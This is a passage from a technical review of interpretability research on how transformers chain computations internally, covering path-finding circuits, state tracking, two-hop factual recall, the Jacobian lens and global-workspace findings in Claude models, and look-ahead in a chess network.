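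The apparent similarity between tasks has the same weakness. Kenney treated each graph's scores as a vector and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Pairs of task types scored between 0.90 and 0.998. But impossible patterns received strongly negative scores in almost every graph, which makes the vectors similar whatever else the graphs contain. Cosine similarity depends on the sum of the products of matching scores. At the reported averages, the five patterns with mutual edges contribute at least 5 × 15² = 1,125 to the sum, compared with 25.7² + 19.8² ≈ 1,052 for loops and chains together.

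Kenney also compares the loops to a biological circuit that filters out brief signals by responding only when evidence arrives along both paths. He leaves open whether loops in transformers do this, and it can't be determined from their shape. Suppose the direct path adds 2.0 to a feature's input and the indirect path adds 1.2. If the threshold is 2.5, the feature activates only when both paths contribute, but if the threshold is 1.0, either path is enough. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to suppress each path in the original model to tell them apart.

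### How pruning and tools change the counts

A census also depends on which connections remain after pruning. Both loops in the four-node graph use B→C, so pruning that weak connection would destroy both and leave the two chains intact. Because pruning tends to keep influential connections, a null model that shuffles only the pruned graph can't separate the transformer's structure from the effects of pruning.

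Kenney tried several pruning thresholds on one graph and got profiles with similarities of 0.84 to 0.99. When he ran a single prompt through Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the similarities between models were 0.86 to 0.91. Changing the threshold can therefore alter the profile about as much as changing the model. A convincing census would report counts at several thresholds for every graph.

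The choice of transcoder also affects the pattern scores. Kenney traced 21 prompts with both cross-layer and ordinary transcoders. Chains narrowly outscored loops in 13 of the cross-layer graphs, while loops outscored chains in all 21 graphs made with ordinary transcoders. Prompts with high loop scores under one method didn't tend to have high loop scores under the other. The overall profiles were still very similar, at 0.98, but the impossible patterns would produce much of that agreement by themselves.

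Newer graphs may change the counts again. Lin and colleagues describe graphs that represent attention with its own nodes instead of freezing it. Some direct links from one MLP feature to another through an attention head might then become chains of two links with a node between them.

Some peer-reviewed work on networks in general offers better ways to do this kind of analysis. *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* (Chen et al.) presents methods that detect combinatorial artefacts that the standard significance test misses. A constraint like the fixed total of loops and chains can create such an artefact. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* (Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo, 2018) studies how feedforward loops cluster and connect in natural and engineered networks, because researchers have mostly analysed motifs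 in isolation. A simple count does not distinguish two loops that share a connection, like those in the four-node graph, from two unrelated loops.

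## How circuits chain into procedures within one forward pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku maps Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin in one forward pass. Each step has to finish before the layer where the next begins, so the number of layers limits the length of such a chain. Researchers have studied this limit most closely in small transformers trained on a single puzzle.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

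Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths through trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, then names a goal leaf and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, the model got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees it hadn't seen.

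Suppose the root is node 7, which leads to 3 and 5, and the goal is node 4. The edges that leave 7 don't reveal which branch contains 4, so the model has to connect 4 to the root before it can output even the first node. Searching down from the root could mean exploring many branches. Climbing from the goal is simpler, because every node has only one parent. This strategy is called backward chaining. If the correct path is 7→3→9→4, it works like this:

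| Layer | What the attention head does | Path held at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal to the final position | 4 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 4 and copies its start | 9→4 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies its start | 3→9→4 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies its start | 7→3→9→4 |

The first layer's head also copies the first node of each edge in the edge list to the position of the second node, much as a previous-token head would. The later heads, which Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, resemble induction heads in reverse. An induction head outputs B after "A B … A", while a deduction head outputs A after "A B … B". Each layer has its own weights, so training had to produce a deduction head separately in each of layers 2 to 6. With L layers, the model can climb L − 1 edges, which is five here.

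Probes gave the first evidence for this account. They scored 0.11 (where 1 is perfect) at reading an edge from the activations at its second node before the first layer, and 1.00 after it. To test whether the model uses this information, the team applied causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input where, if the explanation is right, it should mean the same thing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node, however much they differ elsewhere. The score is

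(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss)

where "random" is a model that gives every token the same score. The swaps preserved close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still fitted the account, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the model confidently wrong. Those two heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

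### What the model does when it runs out of layers

The model handles longer paths partly by using spare positions as working memory. Some tokens, such as commas, contain nothing useful for the task, and others contain only information the model has already copied elsewhere. At several of these "register tokens", the model climbs from other nodes while it climbs from the goal at the final position. The register tokens in the edge list come before the goal in the prompt, so the model builds these partial paths without any information about which will be useful.

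The last layers then join the partial paths. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the two paths share B, so the model can copy the second path over and move up two edges at once. A probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with a score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens with activations from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The model therefore relies on the register tokens when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing one edge per layer.

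The model also has a fallback that doesn't require finding the goal. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its lower node and raises the score of its upper node. A leaf is never an upper node, so its score never rises. If a child of the current node has children of its own, its score rises and isn't lowered. The model therefore favours moves that don't lead to a dead end, which is a reasonable guess on a long path.

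Brinkmann and colleagues analysed one model, and only on prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. They don't claim that large language models use the same mechanism. The prompt also supplies the goal, so the model only has to find a route to it.

### Doubling the distance with each layer

Joining paths can cover much more distance if the model does it in every layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this with a task that repeats the induction step. In the sequence

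b a e b c a b e b d e a

one hop from the final "a" goes back to the previous "a" and takes the letter after it, "b". A second hop goes from that "b" to the one before it and takes the next letter, "c". A model could take one hop per layer, but it can also work on every position at once. Suppose each position already stores a pointer to where one hop leads. If it follows that pointer and copies the pointer stored there, it has a two-hop pointer. Repeating this gives four hops after the next layer and eight after the one after that.

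Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can take k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Their trained models reached the same limits. Those with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, the most tested. The attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the proof. Sanford and colleagues argue that much shallower models of modest width can't do the task if an unproven conjecture about distributed computing is true.

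Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a similar method in models that search graphs, where a node can have several parents. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 1's set includes 3 and node 3's set includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to node 1's set, so each set can double in size with every layer. To test this, the team changed individual attention weights, recorded which ones mattered and used them to reconstruct the computation on 2,000 inputs. They found the method in trained models but not in an untrained one.

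*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a model that finds shortest paths without either kind of chaining, by comparing distances between embeddings of edges.

### Why real models fall short of the limit

Suppose a model has ten layers it can use to extend a path, after an earlier layer has prepared the edges. The two methods would give very different limits:

| Layers available | Edges covered at one per layer | Edges covered by doubling |
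|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2³ = 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

The trained models in these studies completed far fewer than 1,024 steps. One obstacle is width, the number of values in each position's vector. A pointer to one of 1,024 nodes takes only 10 bits, but recording which of those nodes are reachable can take 1,024 bits, and the vector must also hold everything else the model needs at that position. Sanford and colleagues could keep their vectors small because each hop leads to only one place.

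In practice, transformers can find patterns in graphs with far less width than has been proven sufficient. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sequence to Structure*, proved that a transformer can find every copy of a k-node pattern in an n-node graph if its width grows as n^k. For a five-node pattern in a 16-node graph, n^k is more than a million, but they trained models with a width of 384 that found many such patterns.

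The order of facts in the prompt also matters. In most language models, a position can only read from earlier positions, so it can't join its chain of facts to one that appears later. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) predicts that a three-layer model can always chain three facts, but can chain four only if they appear in a suitable order. The trained model was 100% accurate at three steps, 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five.

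Training is probably the biggest obstacle. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did poorly on longer searches, even at distances it had seen in training. Saparov and colleagues got nearly perfect search only after they balanced the distances and removed patterns that would let the model guess. The model still often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than it needed and training therefore didn't favor efficiency. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also complete searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

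As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models didn't learn the task more reliably. These models were tiny, with a width of 16 in the graph-size experiment, and Saparov and colleagues say search might emerge at much larger scales, so their result is weak evidence about today's largest models. But it shows that training may fail to find a procedure that the architecture could run.

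Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the depth limit. According to *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), even a one-layer transformer can then find paths in trees. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a fixed number of layers is enough to choose each next move once the earlier moves are in the input.

### Keeping track of shuffles

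A model that follows a story or a computer program has to track a changing situation. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a simple version of this task, in which a model reads a series of shuffles of three or five objects and gives the order of the objects after each shuffle. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 shuffles.

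The obvious method is to update the order one shuffle at a time, but this model has only 12 layers. A better method uses the fact that two shuffles in a row amount to a single, larger shuffle. With eight shuffles, labelled a to h, the model can combine them as follows:

- layer 1: ab, cd, ef, gh
- layer 2: abcd, efgh
- layer 3: abcdefgh

This method, called an associative scan, can handle 100 shuffles in seven layers. The model stores the combined effect of longer and longer runs of shuffles, rather than working out the order of the objects after each shuffle in turn, as a person following them would.

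A probe at layer 5 could decode the order after about 5 shuffles if the model took one step per layer, or after about 32 if it used an associative scan. Li and colleagues found that the number of shuffles grew roughly exponentially with depth. Activation patching also supported this result. They changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations over the early part of the sequence. In later layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, because the model had already moved the information further along. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation.

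Some models combined the scan with a shortcut. Any shuffle can be broken down into swaps of two objects, and whether the number of swaps is odd or even (the shuffle's parity) rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six when there are three objects. These models computed parity in their early layers and used a scan to determine which of the remaining orders was correct. On sequences longer than those in training, they still got parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the exact order wrong.

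Changing only the order of the training data could determine which method a model learned. The team could also influence the choice by first training pretrained Pythia models to predict only odd or even, after which the models consistently learned the version with the shortcut. Models that used the scan alone tended to handle longer sequences better. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out methods but can't prove that a model uses exactly the algorithm they describe. They also leave open whether models use the same methods to follow a story.

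### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

In the path-finding task, the prompt contains every edge, and the model can learn to apply the same operation in successive layers. A general language model often has to recall facts from its weights, and a fact may be available only in certain layers.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer by reasoning, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Because a model could instead have memorised a link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, the team excluded prompts that it could still answer with part of the question removed, for example when shortened to "The spouse of Imagine is".

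To find out when Lennon appears, researchers copied the activation at "Imagine" into another prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the first hop as complete. In six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, this worked for 46–75% of the questions the models answered correctly. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 16.9.

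The order fits a two-step chain, but replacing Texas with California in the Dallas experiment gives better evidence that a model uses its intermediate answer.

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes too late. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could recall his spouse, it can't pass that result back to them. The average timings only partly support this. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the final answer was wrong than when it was right. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

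A more direct test is back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier layer in the same token position and runs the model from there, so the activation passes through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit because it counts a question as fixed if any pair works. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some might succeed by luck. The result still shows that the model often has the knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it at the right depth.

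### The case for narrow heuristics

Language models might use general procedures less often than this suggests. A model could instead use many narrow rules that together give the right answer on most familiar problems.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) make this case for simple arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four pretrained models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to get the answers right. Many of those neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range.

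Such rules can together produce an exact answer even though no single rule does the subtraction. In an invented example, one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, a second adds a point to numbers from 155 to 165, and a third adds a point to numbers ending in 8 when the operands end in 6 and 8. Then 158 gets three points, and every other number gets two or fewer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

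The same thing could happen in longer problems. Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to sub-problems from the training data. A model that did this would appear to have a general procedure until someone gave it an unfamiliar combination of sub-problems. The clearest evidence for procedures comes from small models trained on one task. Saparov and colleagues had to remove shortcuts from the training data to get reliable search, and nobody does that for the ordinary text used to train language models.

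This is a good reason not to assume that path-finding results carry over to large models. But the arithmetic findings concern a single operation, which could be one step in a procedure. In a problem like (226 − 68) + 40, a model could use a bag of heuristics to reach 158, then pass 158 to a second operation. The model has a procedure if the second operation works with any number the first produces.

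### How to tell a procedure from heuristics

Accuracy on ordinary problems can't separate the two accounts, since both predict good answers there. They differ when an investigator intervenes or makes the problem unfamiliar:

| Test | If the model uses a general procedure | If it uses narrow heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an intermediate result | Later steps continue correctly from the new value | Later steps often fail if the combination is unfamiliar |
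| Make the problem longer | Accuracy holds up to a limit that depends on the number of layers | Accuracy depends on how familiar the parts are |
| Disable one component | Every problem that needs that step suffers | Mainly problems that fit one rule suffer |

The tree model does well on the first two tests. Its deduction heads passed a test in which researchers swapped their outputs between trees, and its main method reached its limit at five edges, as expected from its number of layers. Nikankin and colleagues used the third test on arithmetic. They disabled the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared accuracy on prompts that did and didn't fit that heuristic. They concluded that the combined heuristics explain most of the models' accuracy.

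The two-hop evidence is less decisive. The California swap supports a general procedure, but a stricter test would be to swap in many intermediate answers, including obscure ones, and check whether the model still recalls the right fact about each.

A single model can use both edges given in its prompt and edges memorised in training. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for five-layer models trained on small pieces of one larger graph. To get from node 4 to node 7, one model combined the edges 4→5 and 5→7 from the prompt. But the models had also memorised the larger graph. With a ten-node graph, they learned all its edges before they learned to use only those in the prompt. With 50 nodes, their paths sometimes included edges from the larger graph that were missing from the prompt.

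Such a model might find a correct path by chaining the edges in the prompt or by having memorized the graph. An investigator could distinguish the two by removing an edge from the prompt and checking whether the model still uses it. The tree model climbs from the goal on short paths, but on long ones it also relies on a rule about dead ends, which tests on short paths alone would miss.

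## Intermediate results that many circuits can read

After a model has worked out "Texas" from "Dallas", it may need the state's capital, governor or time zone. A later circuit can supply any of these only if it can read what the earlier circuit wrote to the residual stream. If every pair of circuits used its own format, 50 circuits that identify a state and 20 that use the result would need up to 1,000 separately learned links. With a shared format, each of the 70 circuits would need to learn just one format.

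*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides the most developed evidence for a shared format. The researchers found that Claude models keep many intermediate results in a small set of directions, each tied to a word, and that many circuits can read these results. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a workspace makes selected information available to many specialised systems in the brain. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

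In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda explains why he would expect a shared format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which of these will be useful. Many names lead to "basketball", and many later circuits may use it, so it is efficient to represent the concept in the same direction each time. A result that only one circuit reads could still have a format specific to that circuit.

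### How the Jacobian lens works

An older tool, the logit lens, interprets an intermediate activation by applying the unembedding to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses, so the resulting list of words is often meaningless.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the remaining layers into account. If researchers slightly change the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and token position t, the final-layer activations shift at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a final-layer vector changes per unit change in each number of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resembled training text:

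J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, then apply the model's usual final normalisation and unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

Averaging separates a concept from the use a particular prompt makes of it. Suppose that a small push along one direction raises the scores of four words by these invented amounts:

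| Question about France | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Language | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Continent | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On any one prompt, the answer to the question gains most. Averaged over the prompts, "France" comes first.

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, v = J_ℓᵀ u, where u is the vector the unembedding uses to score that token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that even after averaging, a small step along v raises the token's average score at least as much as a step of the same size in any other direction.

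Including later positions matters because an intermediate result may be an unlikely next word. At "Jordan", for example, the model probably won't output "basketball" immediately, but it may later. Nanda notes that in the paper's quantitative tests, single-position versions of the lens did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The tuned lens trains a matrix at each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. Nanda's explanation is that training rewards the lens for predicting what later layers will compute, while a tiny change to the activation allows little further computation.

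### What the J-space contains

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can combine in many ways to produce the same activation. To define which ones are active, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, in positive amounts. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where the v's can be any k J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. The point in this set closest to an activation is the activation's J-space component.

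That component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To estimate how many vectors were active at once, the team added J-lens vectors until adding another improved the approximation no more than adding a random direction would. The median number of active vectors was about 25 in the middle layers.

Those 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". On lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readouts across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. On lists from one category, nearly all 80 words appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model seems to hold the category, which the lens displays as many of its members. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also suspect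 that 25 overstates the capacity. They say most estimates of human working memory are three or four items.

In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. In the final layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", and the calculation never appeared in the text.

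Claude Opus 4.5 solved a longer problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in a single forward pass. In the readouts, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only near the end. Activation patching showed that each value also affected the answer at the depth where it reached the top rank.

### Swapping an intermediate result

To test whether a model uses a concept that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another one. They express the activation as an amount of each concept's J-lens vector plus a remainder, then swap the two amounts:

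before: c₁ v_spider + c₂ v_ant + remainder

after: c₂ v_spider + c₁ v_ant + remainder

If the activation contained 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it now contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant".

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". Swapping its internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token position changes the answer to "6", although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements chosen randomly from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping a planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.

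Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" swap changed the answer without any second step, because the "spider" vector already contained part of "8", both swaps should work at about the same depth.

To test whether the model also stored the same concept in other directions that worked equally well, the team built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each probe into a J-space component, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component produced the intended answer 61% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the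 time. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

### One concept for several questions

A shared format should allow one edit to change the answers to different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that swapping "France" for "China" in the same way on several prompts made the model give China's capital, language and continent. The paper points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question.

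The swaps worked best for countries. The team also tested months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. Across all four categories, only 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) made the intended answer the most likely one. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101 (53%).

Most failures occurred where the lens had shown little of the original concept, and number words did worst. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, in which case the shared format covers less than the France example suggests. It may instead represent them in the shared format but in directions the lens misses. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

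### Which abilities depend on the J-space

A concept can be visible in the J-space without affecting the task. The team gave the model eight passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named, then swapped the language in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks.

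Other information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To continue a passage with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While the model was just writing, the count didn't appear in the readouts, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change its line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the count was in its J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

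For a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers. They spared words that the intact model was likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking the answer. The effects on Sonnet 4.5 differed greatly between tasks:

| Little affected, even by heavy suppression | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
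| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Heavy suppression reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

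Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. This fits the language experiment, but most of the surviving tasks also let the model choose from options or find the answer in the prompt, which may make them easier for a damaged model. The team can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, but then calling a task automatic would no longer explain why it survives.

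### Connections to the rest of the model

If many circuits read the J-space, the model's weights should be unusually sensitive to it. Anthropic measured how strongly each MLP responded to a J-lens vector compared with a random direction of the same length. The ratio rose to about 10 in the middle layers, but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP write to. Anthropic also reports that, by another measure, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones in some parts of the network.

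The method itself may produce some of this difference, because it searches for directions that strongly affect later output, and a direction often has a stronger effect if the next MLP amplifies it.

Disabling attention heads gives more direct evidence. The researchers identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that best carried J-lens vectors between token positions without scrambling them. At the most affected layers, disabling these heads removed 33% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readouts, compared with 14% for random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore affect what the J-space contains much more than they affect the next word.

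Circuits can combine flexibly if many of them, though not necessarily all, can read the same result. In the original neuroscience theory, by contrast, the workspace sends its contents to every specialised module. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors note in the commentary that a language model may not have such modules, so it is unclear what "global broadcast" would mean in one.

### What the lens misses

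The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no token for twenty-two even if they represent it as a single direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests an extension for multi-token concepts on five open models.

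A readout is also an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations: these layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or their format may differ too much from the final layer's for an averaged matrix to translate.

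The lens is also a first-order approximation, so it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a later feature activates only when its input exceeds 2.5, and the input is now 2.0. A tiny increase does nothing, but an increase of 1.0 would activate the feature. Averaging over prompts adds another error, since the average may be wrong for a particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting bias and reports a modified lens that is significantly better at reading the correct intermediate concepts.

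### Tests on open models

Nanda and two students built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using just 25 prompts. They reproduced several of the effects, with varying strength:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Changing the item a model says it was thinking of | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in the J-space on request | Moderate success |
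| Distinct early, middle and late bands of layers | Present, but less clean |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

Nanda thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model. He considers the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the lens partly reveals. He is less sure about the detailed claims about how that memory is structured. He expects errors in the J-lens vectors to do more harm when researchers use the vectors to change activations than when they use them only to read activations.

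The result on two-step questions matters most for chaining, but it may have another explanation. Nanda suggests that the vector for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of a "Frenchness" direction and an "is a capital city" direction. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then find "Frenchness" and "capital" in parallel and add them, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Even then, swapping France for China would change the answer. He thinks this shortcut is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. On Qwen, his questions may have been too easy to reveal a second step.

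The basic swap does work in other models. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets visitors explore the spider question on a Qwen model. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the Dallas test on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers. At "Dallas", the J-lens showed Texas from about layer 7, while the logit lens didn't until layer 22. Swapping Texas for California at that position changed the answer to Sacramento. The same swap failed at the last token, even though the lens still showed Texas there and copying over the whole activation worked. So even when the lens shows a word, swapping its J-lens vector may not be enough to control the next step.

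*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a related experiment that used a different lens on models that process both images and text. In 40 multi-step questions based on national flags, replacing the country concept could redirect the final answer, and replacing the capital as well gave better control over that answer.

A swap is more informative when each explanation predicts a different answer. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes such a test for small models with separate modules. One module tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers insert a message from another input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and ask where the football is. If the location module doesn't use the message, it will output "room".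 If it only passes on a finished answer contained in the message, it will output "kitchen". If it combines the message "Bill" with its own information about where Bill is, it will output "hospital".

In the main 6.9-million-parameter models, the inserted message led to "hospital"-type answers 97% of the time. But two other models that differed only in their training data gave opposite results, with one combining information and the other passing on finished answers. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch had not distinguished these two models.

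Researchers could try a similar test with the J-lens. A prompt might describe a fictional world in which Oslo is the capital of France and Lima is the capital of China, then ask for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Researchers would swap the "France" vector for the "China" vector only in the question. If the swap had no effect, the model would answer "Oslo". "Beijing" would suggest that the "China" vector also carried information about China's usual capital, while "Lima" would show that a later step had used the new country to look up a fact in the prompt.

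## Look-ahead in networks trained on games

Planning is hard to detect in a language model because nobody knows in advance what the model's plan should be. In many chess positions, though, only one sequence of moves wins, so researchers can look for representations of those moves inside a network and see what happens when they disrupt them.

### A future move in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. The study used only the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. Such a network plays far better than most amateurs even without search.

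Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and each token can use information from all the others. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents future moves at the squares those moves involve.

In one of the chess positions studied, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Someone who considers only the next move sees a lost knight. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, where the rook lands.

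Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the team selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any in which a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. Only 22,500 puzzles remained, so the results provide little evidence about how Leela plays ordinary positions.

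For activation patching, the team made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. This focused the test on whatever Leela computes and the weaker network doesn't.

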